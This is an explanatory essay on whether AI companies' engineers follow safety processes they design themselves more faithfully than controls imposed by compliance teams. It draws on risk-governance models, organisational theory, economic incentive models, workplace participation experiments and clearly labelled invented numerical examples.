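# Engineer-Led and Compliance-Imposed Safety Processes in AI Companies

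## What is being compared, and what counts as adoption

Companies that develop advanced AI models run several safety processes. They test models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks. Before release, a product or model must pass a launch review, which is a set of checks and approvals. The companies also restrict who inside the company can use an unreleased model, and when something goes wrong, they hold an incident review to find out why. Many publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger, and system cards, which are safety reports that accompany models.

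Safety processes in AI companies can come from engineers, compliance departments, executives or legislatures. Here, an engineer-led process is a safety process proposed or substantially redesigned by the engineers who carry it out. A compliance-imposed control is a check or restriction required by a compliance, legal or risk team that does not build the system. The claim to examine is that people take up engineer-led processes more readily than compliance-imposed controls, and that AI systems are safer as a result.

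### The people around a safety process

Product engineers build the software through which customers use a model, and research engineers train and test the model itself. Either group may have to run a safety check, which takes time from launch work in the same week. Responsibility for risk usually runs up their management chain. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposed that the manager of each AI product be responsible at large technology companies and the research lead of each project at smaller laboratories, with ultimate responsibility held by an executive such as the chief technology officer.

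Embedded safety staff work inside or close to engineering teams but have safety as their main job. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. In the studies from before 2023, individual advocates did most of this work and improvised. Later studies describe dedicated engineers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. There are often too few of them, and they work to the product teams' timetables.

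Compliance, legal and risk teams interpret the law, write policies and templates, and monitor whether others follow them. Executives decide whether to release a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve developers and found that rules for this go/no-go decision were the best-developed part of their decision-making provisions. The details differ considerably. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. Anthropic's framework assigned approval of training and deployment decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer. At Amazon, a report that a model has crossed a critical threshold goes to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

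Regulators influence safety processes from outside the company. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. According to the Code's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories commit to carrying out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and to reporting their measures to the EU's AI Office. The Code also calls for companies to let staff challenge risk decisions internally and not to retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities, according to an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling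 and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

### The three lines model

A standard way to sort these roles in risk management is the "three lines" model, which spread through banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. People in the first line provide the products or services and manage the risks that come with them. People in the second line offer expertise and support on risk, and also monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the arrangement works.

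Schuett assigns an AI company's engineers and their managers to the first line and its risk, legal and compliance teams to the second. Engineer-led processes correspond only loosely to the first line, and compliance-imposed controls only loosely to the second. The IIA's lines are roles, not departments, so one team, or even one person, can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The people who do the work remain responsible for managing risk, whoever wrote the procedure. Schuett adds that a legal team belongs to the second line only while it advises, and can be part of the first once it is itself responsible for ensuring compliance. A lawyer with the power to block a launch is therefore hard to assign to either line, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell which of the two Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to.

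Internal audit matters here because it is the function best placed to find out whether people follow a process that is officially in force. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks they scored 0% for internal audit. The Code may change this. Under its Measure 8.1, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories assign responsibility for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, which closely matches the three lines plus the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say AI auditors could examine whether dangerous-capability tests reflect a model's real behaviour, whether access controls and incident response work in live systems, and whether release gates and escalation rules function. They expect audits of the model itself to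 give the most direct evidence, but also to cost the most, go out of date fastest and delay launches the most.

The model sets out who is responsible for what, but Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk, in AI or elsewhere. He also reports criticisms from finance that apply directly to compliance-imposed controls: risk teams often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee, and they may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them.

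### Who proposed it, and whether it is compulsory

Arguments about engineer-led safety tend to conflate who wrote a safety process with whether people may decline to follow it. Engineers or compliance staff may write the process, and it may be optional or mandatory. All four combinations occur, or easily could.

An engineer who tests a model for bias after talking with a colleague is following an optional process that engineers created themselves. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which fairness testing began this way, sometimes in what one study called "water cooler conversations". Engineers can also help write a rule that binds them. The same review describes an impact assessment template that a research team designed in 2024 with AI developers and compliance specialists, to suit both the EU AI Act and ordinary development work. If a company required teams to complete such a template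 before launch, the process would be compulsory even though engineers had helped write it.

A compliance checklist that every team must complete is a familiar example of a process that is both compulsory and imposed from outside the team. The review reports that organisations are turning voluntary guidelines into such checklists. But people outside engineering also write optional material. Companies adapt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework as they see fit, and a legal department can circulate a template that teams are free to ignore.

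A process can also be compulsory for some people and not others. A company chooses whether to sign the EU Code, but once it has signed, its engineers can't choose whether to do the assessments that follow. Similarly, under SB-53, developers write their own frameworks but can be fined for departing from them.

The usual comparison is between a practice that some engineers adopted voluntarily and a check that everyone must pass. These differ both in who designed them and in whether they are compulsory, so either could explain a difference in how well people follow them. Compulsion also distorts adoption figures predictably. Nearly everyone signs a compulsory check, including people who think it pointless, while an optional practice attracts mainly willing people, who can be expected to do it with some care. A fair test of whether the designer matters would compare two compulsory processes,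 or two optional ones, that differ in who designed them.

### In force, in use, and effective

"Adoption" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a process can succeed in one sense and fail in another. Health researchers already have terms for such distinctions. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (2023) sets out the ones that Proctor and colleagues introduced in 2011. Adoption is the intention, initial decision or action to use a practice. Fidelity is how closely people carry it out as its designers intended. Penetration is the share of eligible cases it reaches, and sustainability is the extent to which it lasts. *Implementation capital* (2019) describes how researchers separate all of these from later results, such as whether a service works and whether patients do better.

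A coarser division is enough for AI companies. *Formal adoption* means the process is officially in force, whether or not people follow it. *Routine use* means people carry it out properly in ordinary work, including under deadline. It therefore covers fidelity, penetration and sustainability. *Protective effect* is the harm or faults the process prevents.

Formal adoption is the easiest of these for an outsider to see. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, which they acknowledge may not reflect actual practice. Organisation scholars call a gap between official policy and daily practice "decoupling". In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises because they had no time for anything deeper.

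Routine use is harder to measure than it looks. The same review cites a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant or which were appropriate. A log of their tool runs would still have shown full compliance. Some companies now include documentation in their staff's performance targets. This keeps staff producing documents, but managers can't tell from this whether anyone thought about the contents.

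Even a process that is used faithfully may not protect anyone. Deng and colleagues found that most responsible AI tools examine a model's outputs and give little help with labelling training data, where much bias enters. A team could apply such a tool correctly at every launch and still miss a fault the tool cannot detect. Protective effect is also the hardest of the three to observe, because a fault that a check missed may not be discovered for months, if ever. One way to test for it is to plant known faults and count how many the check finds.

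### An invented example

Suppose that a company has two safety checks, both officially in force. All the figures here are made up. A compliance team imposed one of the checks, and someone signs it off at every launch, but engineers do it properly in only 30% of launches. When they do, it catches 80% of serious faults. Engineers designed the other check themselves. They do it properly in 90% of launches, but it is a lighter test and catches only 40% of faults. If a check that is not done properly catches nothing, and faults are spread evenly across launches, then:

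share of faults stopped = share of launches in which engineers do the check properly × share of faults it then catches

| Invented case | Done properly | Catches when done properly | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed check | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Engineer-designed check | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Imposed check, with better use | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The engineer-designed check stops 36% of faults and the imposed check stops 24%, although the imposed check is twice as good at finding faults when done properly and has a signature at every launch. If managers allow enough time for engineers to do the imposed check properly in 50% of launches, it stops 40% of faults, more than the engineer-designed check. The break-even point is 45% of launches, since 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. Judging which check is better therefore requires both the rates of use and the catch rates.

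The result also depends heavily on the assumption that faults are spread evenly across launches. Engineers are most likely to skip a check when they are in a hurry, and hurried launches may well contain more faults. If the 10% of launches in which they skip their own check contain half of all faults, that check catches 40% of the other half, or 20% overall. That is below the imposed check's 24%, provided that the lapses in the imposed check are not also concentrated in launches with more faults.

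The company can also run both checks. If they work as in the first two rows and their misses are independent of each other, together they let through 0.76 × 0.64, or about 49%, of faults and stop about 51%. This estimate is optimistic because two checks that test for the same thing will tend to miss the same faults, and the time engineers spend on one may leave less for the other.

### The selection problem

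Even if a survey of many companies found the pattern in the table, with engineers following their own checks far more often than imposed ones, it would not show that authorship was the cause. Engineers tend to propose checks they already find acceptable, such as a test that runs automatically or a review that fits into an existing meeting. Compliance teams often have to require what nobody volunteered to do. The two groups of checks would therefore differ in effort and convenience even if engineers did not care who had written them.

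In another invented example, engineers do each easy check properly in 90% of launches and each burdensome one in 30%, regardless of who proposed it. Engineers propose eight easy checks and two burdensome ones, while compliance staff propose two easy and eight burdensome. The average rate of proper use is then 78% for the engineers' checks and 42% for those from compliance. This gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in burden, but it could be mistaken for an effect of authorship.

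The teams also select themselves. A team that designs its own safety check probably already cared about safety, and might have followed an imposed check just as well. Failed engineer-led processes are more likely to go uncounted. An engineer's proposal that colleagues ignored in its first month leaves little trace, whereas a compulsory check that everyone ignores stays in the policy manual and counts as a failure for compliance.

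To isolate the effect of authorship, a researcher would have to give comparable teams the same check and vary only who chose or wrote it. Direct comparisons inside AI companies are scarce, and Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments of any kind among their 161 studies. Redesigning an imposed check with its users is more practical, but it changes the check's content as well as its authorship. A manager might not mind which change produced the improvement, but the difference matters for the general claim because, if the improvement came from convenience, a compliance team could get the same result by writing an easier check.

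Selection may affect how much a check catches as well as how often people do it. Schuett reports that one weakness of the three lines model in finance is that the people who take risks have often had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing them. Engineers responsible for a launch date have a similar reason to prefer a quick test to a thorough one, so the 90% and the 40% in the invented example could have the same cause. Compliance staff do not have to find time to do the checks they write, so they can more easily require a thorough one that nobody has time to finish.

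## Why the source of a rule might affect whether engineers follow it

If engineers follow their own checks more faithfully than compliance-imposed ones that take the same amount of work, there are several possible reasons. The engineers may have known more about the work than the compliance staff did, felt bound by a decision they helped make, or written a rule that was easier to use.

### Knowledge of the work and a voice in the rule

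People who do a job every day know things about it that policy documents don't contain. An engineer who runs safety tests before each release knows which test fails at random and which test data no longer resemble what customers send to the model, while a compliance officer working from a legal template usually does not. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) describes a similar problem in traditional factories, where industrial engineers set work methods from handbooks without knowing the conditions on the line. Foremen under pressure to keep production moving let workers improvise. Only the standard time for each job remains from the original analysis, and managers use it to catch people who are slacking.

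If the source of a rule matters because of local knowledge, engineer-led processes should be easier to follow and also catch more faults, since the engineers who write them know where the existing checks fail. Engineers who didn't help write them should also benefit, provided they do similar work.

Ownership and fair procedure are two explanations of why engineers might be motivated to follow a rule. The ownership explanation is that people put more effort into a rule they chose or wrote. The fair-procedure explanation is that people accept a rule if they had a genuine hearing, even when the decision went against them. In a large company, for example, four engineers in a department of forty might write a launch check. Ownership could motivate only those four, but a fair hearing could win over the other thirty-six, including those who argued for something else. People hired later had no part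 in writing or discussing the check, so neither would motivate them unless they also get a chance to revise it.

Adler and Borys describe a workplace where the people who knew the work also had a say in its rules. At NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that used Toyota's methods, workers and supervisors themselves timed the jobs and wrote down the best method in great detail. The plant had no separate methods engineers. One worker, who had previously worked for General Motors at the same site, said he followed the procedure because it made sense, and that being responsible for it gave workers pride in their jobs. NUMMI had many strict rules, so his approval can't have come from a lack of them. But this is one man's account, and it isn't clear from it whether he valued having a say or the quality of the method.

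Another organisation in the same article had recently been certified under ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Its engineers wrote procedures and handed them to production workers, who had to sign them like contracts. The engineers did discuss the procedures with the workers, but one worker said "it's not like we get to discuss it with them". Management said the signatures left an audit trail in case of quality problems. The workers saw them as "a way for the higher-ups to cover their asses", and covert work-arounds were common.

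The engineers were the outsiders in that factory. Being engineers gave them no special authority with the people who had to follow their rules, and a central safety-engineering team that writes checks for product engineers could meet the same resentment. The case also suggests why staff comply less with rules they see as management protecting itself. If a form exists to establish who is to blame, a signature is enough, and doing the work behind it adds nothing. Adler and Borys add that senior people can push blame down a hierarchy more easily than their subordinates can push it up, which gives the people at the bottom good reason to be suspicious. Adler and Borys do not measure how often the workers departed from the procedures, so the case illustrates the argument but does not show how large the effect is.

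### Enabling and coercive rules

Adler and Borys tried to explain why studies of formalisation (the extent of an organisation's written rules, procedures and instructions) disagreed. A 1978 study of an electronics firm and a radio station had linked written rules to stress, absence and less innovation. A 1981 study of technical professionals found that, on balance, rules made people feel less alienated, mainly by clarifying each person's job. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had counted rules without asking what kind they were. They distinguished *enabling* procedures, which help people do their work and cope with the unexpected, from *coercive* ones, which management uses to extract effort and compliance from people it does not trust.

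Adler and Borys took the distinction from the design of machines. During the 1970s, Xerox photocopiers became so complicated that users walked away from paper jams. The company's engineers had long wanted a copier that required no intelligence to use, and one television commercial showed a monkey operating one. Xerox eventually gave up that aim and redesigned the machine so that users could see what was happening inside and clear jams themselves. Jams became much less of a problem, even if they were just as frequent. Adler and Borys used this kind of research to identify four features that also distinguish good procedures from bad ones.

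| Feature | Coercive procedure | Enabling procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Any deviation is suspect, and users must call someone else when something breaks | Users can put problems right, and a breakdown is a reason to improve the procedure |
| Internal transparency | A list of duties without reasons | Reasons for the steps, examples of good work, and feedback on results |
| Global transparency | Users see only their own task | Users see where their task fits and what becomes of their suggestions |
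| Flexibility | Only a supervisor can approve skipping a step | Users choose between routes, with guidance |

In an enabling launch check, an engineer could see which result caused a failure and rerun only that part. The engineer would know what harm each test is meant to detect and who reads the results next, and could follow a shorter process for a small interface change than for a new model.

The case in the article that most resembles a launch review is a complex procedure for making minor changes to existing products. A task force found that engineers under time pressure were secretly skipping steps, and that this was sometimes safe. The new procedure set out four routes, with guidelines for choosing between them, so that engineers could take short cuts openly. This was participatory redesign of a sort, but besides listening to the engineers, someone had to find out which of the skipped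 steps were useless and which were merely inconvenient.

None of the four features depends on who writes the rule. Adler and Borys expect them to appear more often when users take part in the design, as they did at Xerox, where the team tested a long series of prototypes on them. But a compliance team could also test drafts on engineers, explain its reasons and provide a short route for low-risk launches. If engineers used that team's check as much as they use their own, that would suggest design matters more than authorship.

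Managers can undermine a well-designed procedure by misusing it. One company built a tracking system to make its engineering changes easier to follow. Within months, some managers were using it to badger their own engineers and disparage rival departments. A senior manager feared that people would start to game it and insisted that procedures be "tools, not weapons". An AI company could misuse an incident log in the same way if it held the number of reports a team filed against that team.

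The theory is limited to attitudes to rules, and a check that engineers like may still find few faults. Adler and Borys also left it to later researchers to test whether the features have the effects they expected. They state that enabling rules are not available when an organisation's goals diverge from those of its employees. Engineers and their employer may well agree that a model should be safe but disagree about whether this week's launch should wait.

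### Rules adopted for the benefit of outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why an organisation would adopt a rule and then let people ignore it. They argued that laws, professional standards and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation that adopts the expected policies and departments gains legitimacy and resources, and can defend itself against claims of negligence, whether or not the policies work. In one of their examples, organisations add safety programmes and safety professionals as safety becomes a matter of law and public concern.

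Rules that suit a whole industry are general, while technical work varies from case to case, so the official policy often fits badly when people have to apply it. Different outside groups may also want incompatible things. The organisation would lose legitimacy if it dropped the policy, but enforcing it strictly would slow the work and create a record of how badly the policy fits. Decoupling avoids both problems. The organisation keeps the policy but lets staff work as circumstances require, and it reduces inspection or makes it ceremonial. It may also stop looking at results. Meyer and Rowan claimed that hospitals tried to ignore information about cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement.

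They did not regard a mostly ceremonial process as simple fraud, because managers and staff assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and committed employees quietly do what is needed to make things work. Engineers at a company with such a safety process may therefore still do useful checks that aren't in any policy. An outsider reading the policy would overestimate the official process and miss the informal one.

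Decoupling is easiest where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but Meyer and Rowan group research and development units with schools because both use uncertain methods and produce output that is hard to appraise. The safety of an advanced AI model is also hard to appraise. A company gets credit for a frontier safety framework as soon as it publishes one, long before anyone can tell whether the framework has prevented harm.

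On this account, the source that matters is pressure from outside the company, which usually arrives through the compliance department. A process that engineers invented could decouple in the same way once the company began to advertise it. The article is theoretical, built on propositions and illustrations, and does not compare how well staff follow imposed rules and rules they made themselves. It also argues that inspection, the obvious remedy, can lower morale even when it uncovers real neglect, because people see that their competence and good faith are not taken for granted.

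### When a worker has more than one task

Economists have a simpler explanation for neglected checks that assumes nothing about fairness or legitimacy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. This may make teachers work harder at what the tests cover, but it also draws time away from curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. They mention a South Carolina teacher who passed the answers to a statewide test to her classes in 1989 to improve her own rating.

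A version of their model with two tasks shows how this happens. An engineer spends *t*₁ hours on launch work, which the employer can measure, and *t*₂ hours on safety checks, which it can't. Pay consists of a fixed salary β plus a reward α for each unit of measured launch work. The engineer's effort has a personal cost *C*, which depends only on total hours. Leaving aside the effect of risk, which does not change how the engineer divides the time, they choose the hours that maximise

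β + α*t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

An extra hour of launch work is as tiring as an extra hour of checking, but only launch work earns the reward α. If α is above zero, the engineer therefore does no checking and works on the launch until the effort of another hour would outweigh α.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly without extra pay. But if α is zero, the engineer doesn't mind how the hours up to that point are divided and will follow the employer's wishes, including a request to do the check. They show from this that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract among those they consider is a fixed salary with no bonus for the measured task, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. Rewarding launches less can therefore do more to get a check done than any change to the check itself.

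The result is this stark because the two tasks compete for the same hours and have no other effect on each other. In a more general version, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more launch work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more checking. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which launch work raises the cost of a further hour of checking, and *C*₂₂ is how fast that cost rises as checking increases. When the tasks compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward launches less. When one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and rewarding launches also increases checking. This might happen with an automated test that also finds the ordinary bugs that delay launches. Engineers who redesign a check can sometimes find such an overlap, which a compliance team is less likely to know about.

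### A check that takes four hours

In an invented example of the theory, a check takes 4 hours per launch and finds one serious fault in every 50 launches, so the company does 200 hours of checking for each fault found. If a serious fault does damage equivalent to 1,000 hours of work, the check prevents the equivalent of 20 hours of damage per launch on average, which clearly justifies the 4 hours it takes.

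The engineer who has to do the check gets credit only for launching on time. If a launch without the check is always on time, and each hour of checking adds 2 percentage points to the chance of missing the date, the four-hour check adds 8 points. The check also has a 1-in-50 chance of finding a serious fault, which adds about 2 more points if finding one always delays the launch. In total, the check lowers the engineer's chance of getting credit by about 10 percentage points.

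The engineer may still care about catching faults. Let *v* be how much finding one matters to them, measured in on-time launches. They will do the check if *v*/50 is greater than 0.10, that is, if *v* is more than 5.

| Invented case | Time | What the manager sees | How much a serious fault must matter before the engineer does the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional check | 4 hours | Launch date | More than 5 on-time launches |
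| Sign-off required | 4 hours | Launch date and signature | More than 5, if signing falsely carries no cost |
| Redesigned by the team | 30 minutes | Launch date | More than 1.5 on-time launches |

When the check is optional, only unusually concerned engineers do it. Requiring a sign-off lets the manager count signatures, but signing takes only a moment. Formal adoption rises to 100%, while routine use may hardly change. The requirement works for some engineers, who will refuse to sign for work they have not done. For the rest, someone has to inspect the records. If being caught with a false signature is as bad for an engineer as a late launch, an auditor must examine more than 10% of launches to make the 4-hour check worth doing for someone who doesn't care about faults at all.

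In the third case, the team cuts the check to 30 minutes without loss of quality. The time it takes now lowers the chance of an on-time launch by 1 percentage point instead of 8, and the total reduction falls to about 3 points. An engineer for whom a serious fault matters as much as three on-time launches would skip the long check but do the short one. The company also finds a fault for every 25 hours of checking instead of every 200. But an engineer who cares only about the launch date skips even the 30-minute version, because the redesign made the check shorter without giving them a reason to do it. An auditor would still be useful, but would now need to inspect just over 3% of launches. Redesign and enforcement work together here, although companies often discuss them as alternatives.

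Of the remaining 3 percentage points, 2 come from finding faults, so if the team shortens the check again, its members gain most by removing the parts that find faults. They could do this without realizing it, because a test that keeps delaying launches will look like the obvious one to remove. Someone who isn't waiting for the launch may see the test differently.

A manager could instead delay the launch by four hours, or stop giving credit for punctuality alone. Finding out how often engineers are credited only for punctuality would require interviews with practitioners. The example also leaves out the hours later spent repairing undetected faults, which would leave even less time for checking.

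### The case for imposing checks

There is an economic as well as a legal case for imposing rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing whatever competes with it. Many offices, for example, forbid personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on their length. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A release system that stays locked until the test results are in applies the same principle by removing the option to launch unchecked, which consultation alone cannot do.

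Engineers also share the deadline, and if they skip a test, the model may give dangerous advice that injures users or strangers. The engineer responsible may have changed jobs by the time anyone notices. The company may not pay for all of the harm either. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model concerns what is best for employer and worker together, so it leaves out harm to third parties unless the employer pays for it. A company that doesn't pay for all of the harm would do too little checking even if it managed its own interests perfectly. This is an argument for legal duties, because a compliance department that answers to the same executives has no obvious reason to demand more checking than they do.

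Local knowledge is also least reliable for rare events. On the figures above, an engineer with ten launches a year would see the 4-hour check find a serious fault about once in five years, and would experience it as a waste of time. A central team that sees 500 launches a year would see ten such faults, and could use evidence no single engineer has to justify the check. It would still have to share that evidence with engineers who had never seen the check find anything.

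Even engineers who want a safety check may be unable to adopt it alone. Two teams competing for the same launch slot might each be willing to spend four hours on the check if the other did too, but a team that does it alone falls behind. Neither can bind the other, so a rule from above gives both what they want. Adler and Borys cite the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who in 1954 used safety rules as his example of rules that serve both managers and workers. Engineers could write such a rule themselves, but someone with authority over both teams has to make it compulsory. Between rival companies, the requirement usually has to come from a law or a binding agreement.

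The argument from independence would hold even if engineers had unlimited time. People tend to judge their own work kindly and repeat their own mistakes. An engineer who wrongly assumed while building a system that users would never upload a certain kind of file will probably not think to test the system with one.

In an invented example, a system has ten serious faults, six of them careless slips and four caused by mistaken assumptions. The system's author finds five of the slips and none of the mistaken assumptions. An outside reviewer who knows the system less well finds three slips and two mistaken assumptions. Together they find at least seven faults, although the reviewer would seem redundant if we compared only their totals of five each.

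Holmstrom and Milgrom give another reason to separate the two jobs. When an employer divides tasks between two similar workers, and one is to put in more effort than the other, it is best to give the harder-working one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. In an AI company, this would mean rewarding engineers strongly for launches and having a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on them. Paying the reviewer for each completed review would recreate the original problem, because it would reward speed and draw effort away from care, which is harder to measure.

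Some tasks are hard to divide this way. Although a reviewer can take over a security test at the end of development, the care that goes into writing the code still depends on the engineer, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that speed and quality in the same piece of work may be inseparable. Independent reviewers also tend to know less about the work they judge, as the criticisms of risk teams in finance suggest. Companies can reduce this problem by having engineers help design the tests while someone outside the team decides whether the results are good enough.

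### Predictions that separate the theories

Almost any of these mechanisms could explain a survey finding that engineers used their own checks more than imposed ones. But they would lead to different results if a company changed one thing and left the rest alone.

Changing the reward for punctuality would test Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. As that reward grows, the same engineers should use the same check properly less often, even if they wrote it themselves. A new sign-off should produce many more signatures but help engineers find few additional faults. If engineers kept doing their own checks carefully however much they stood to gain from the launch, their effort would depend on something this version of the model leaves out.

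Adler and Borys's theory concerns how a rule is designed rather than who wrote it. It implies that engineers should welcome a compliance-written check with the four features about as much as one written by engineers, provided that managers and engineers broadly want the same thing. A check without those features should cause the same resentment as the ISO 9000 procedures did, even if engineers wrote it.

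If local knowledge explains the difference between engineer-led and imposed processes, the engineer-led process should find more faults even when people use both equally. Copying that process should help another team just as much if it does the same kind of work, but only a little if its product is very different. Ownership and rewards would not produce this pattern.

Meyer and Rowan's predictions are about whole companies. Under the same laws and public pressure, companies' written policies should become more similar while their practices continue to differ. The gap between policy and practice should be widest where outsiders cannot judge results, and companies should be slow to collect data that would show whether their checks work. Who wrote the process should make little difference once the company depends on it for its reputation.

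According to the argument from independence, outside reviewers will find certain faults that the builders miss, even when the builders have plenty of time and nothing to lose by finding them. The argument is not about how willingly people use a check.

Of these mechanisms, only ownership implies that people will use a rule better simply because they chose it, even if an imposed rule has identical wording. Fair procedure implies a similar improvement among people who were heard but lost the argument. Researchers can test both predictions without access to an AI company.

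## Experiments comparing chosen rules with imposed ones

Experiments on the effects of ownership and a fair hearing began in a factory in the 1940s. The early experiments changed several other things besides who chose the rule. Later experiments isolated the effect of choice better and found that it depends heavily on circumstances.

### A pyjama factory in Virginia

The Harwood Manufacturing Corporation made pyjamas in Marion, Virginia, and paid its workers by the piece. When managers changed a job, they also changed the piece rate, and output often fell while workers complained or quit. *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948) tested whether giving workers a say in these changes would help. Lester Coch was the factory's personnel manager, and John French was a psychologist who advised it.

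*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes an experiment that compared three ways of changing workers' jobs. Managers called the control group of 18 pressers into the office, told them that competition required a new method and a new rate, and took questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design their new job and set its rate. In two smaller groups, of eight and seven workers, everyone took part.

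The two small groups soon produced about 14% more than before the change. The group with representatives also returned to its old output, but the control group did not. Three members of the control group left within 40 days, while nobody left the other groups. If quitting were unrelated to how managers introduced the change, the chance that all three quitters among the 46 workers came from the control group would be about 5%. This figure overstates the evidence, because workers who share a grievance may leave together.

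Managers broke up the control group after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later, Coch and French reunited the 13 who remained, gave them another pressing job of similar difficulty, and this time let everyone take part. They quickly reached the required output. This is better evidence than comparing pressers with folders, because the same people responded differently the second time. But five of the original 18 were missing, and the rest had seen what happened to the group after it resisted the first change.

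The pressers were also a poor choice of control group. Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who oversaw the research at Harwood until his death in 1947, had already singled them out as a close-knit group that held down production and turned on a member who produced too much. Managers also gave the other groups a more vivid explanation, showing them two garments and saying that one had sold a year earlier for twice the current price of the other. Bartlem and Locke (1981) argued in *The Coch and French Study* that such differences, including how fair the workers thought the new piece rates were, could explain the results without any effect of participation.

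Desmond and Wilson question how much say the workers had. The workers could help decide how to do the job, but managers had already decided that it must become cheaper. The workers had recently joined a union to negotiate their piece rates, and William Gomberg, one of its officials, later said that nobody had told the union about the experiment. A union official could have challenged the story of the two garments, since US consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. An AI company would give engineers a similarly limited say if it asked them to design the form for a safety review after executives had fixed the launch date.

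French, Israel and Ås (1960) tested the same idea, with the union's cooperation, in *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*. They studied nine groups of four workers in a shoe factory and gave some groups more say over matters such as the division of work and training. These groups produced no more than the others. Their attitudes to management were somewhat better, mainly among workers who thought it proper to have such a say. The researchers suggested that the decisions had too little to do with output to affect it. By the same reasoning, engineers who help choose the layout of a safety form may like the form better without finding any more faults.

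### The same bonus, written by some workers and imposed on others

*Impact of Employee Participation in the Development of Pay Incentive Plans* (Lawler and Hackman, 1969) came closer to varying only who wrote the rules. The subjects were part-time workers who cleaned buildings in the evening and were often absent. Three work groups each designed a bonus for good attendance, and the company then imposed the same plans on other groups. Attendance rose from about 88% of scheduled hours to about 94% in the groups that wrote the plans, which halved absence. The other groups showed no significant improvement.

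The plans were worded identically, but a bonus that one crew designs around its own shifts and habits may suit another crew less well, so part of the difference could come from local knowledge. The crews that wrote the plans had also spent meetings discussing them. Lawler and Hackman thought these workers might have understood the plans better, felt more committed to them and trusted management more. If better understanding explained the difference, a compliance team could get some of the benefit by taking the time to explain its rules. There were also very few groups, so one unusually good or bad supervisor could have affected the result considerably.

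Scheflen, Lawler and Hackman (1971) followed up a year later. Management had dropped the attendance bonus plans in two of the three groups that designed their own, and attendance there had fallen below its original level. It remained high in the third group, which still had its bonus. Having designed the plan evidently did not keep attendance up once the bonus was gone. Scheflen and colleagues thought the managers might have dropped the plans so easily because they had not helped design them. A safety check that engineers design for themselves could be dropped in the same way if the executive in charge of launches has no stake in it.

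The cleaners were also choosing how to be paid for attendance, which was easy for them and is simple to measure. No competing task earned them a larger bonus. The engineer in the earlier example, who gets credit for launching on time but not for checking, has much more reason to abandon their own rule.

### Goals assigned with and without a reason

Psychologists have studied the same question with work goals, such as the number of ideas to produce in a fixed time. In the 1980s, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about the answer. Latham's experiments indicated that people did about as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped to set. Erez's experiments indicated that helping to set a goal made people more committed to it and improved their performance. Both had good evidence, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective published by the Society for Industrial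 and Organizational Psychology.

A fair comparison has to hold the difficulty of the goal constant, because people may choose harder or easier goals than a manager would, and hard goals generally lead to more output. Researchers can do this by letting one person negotiate a goal and then assigning the same goal to someone else. Any remaining difference in performance can't be due to the goal's difficulty. An experiment on launch checks would need the same precaution, because a team that set its own target might test 50 prompts where a compliance team would require 500.

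Latham and Erez agreed to settle the dispute together, with Edwin Locke, a psychologist who had worked with both of them, as mediator. Each searched the other's studies for differences in procedure that might explain the results. In 1988 Latham, Erez and Locke published four experiments that Latham and Erez had designed together and run at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. This unusual arrangement prevented either side from dismissing an unwelcome result by blaming the experiment's design.

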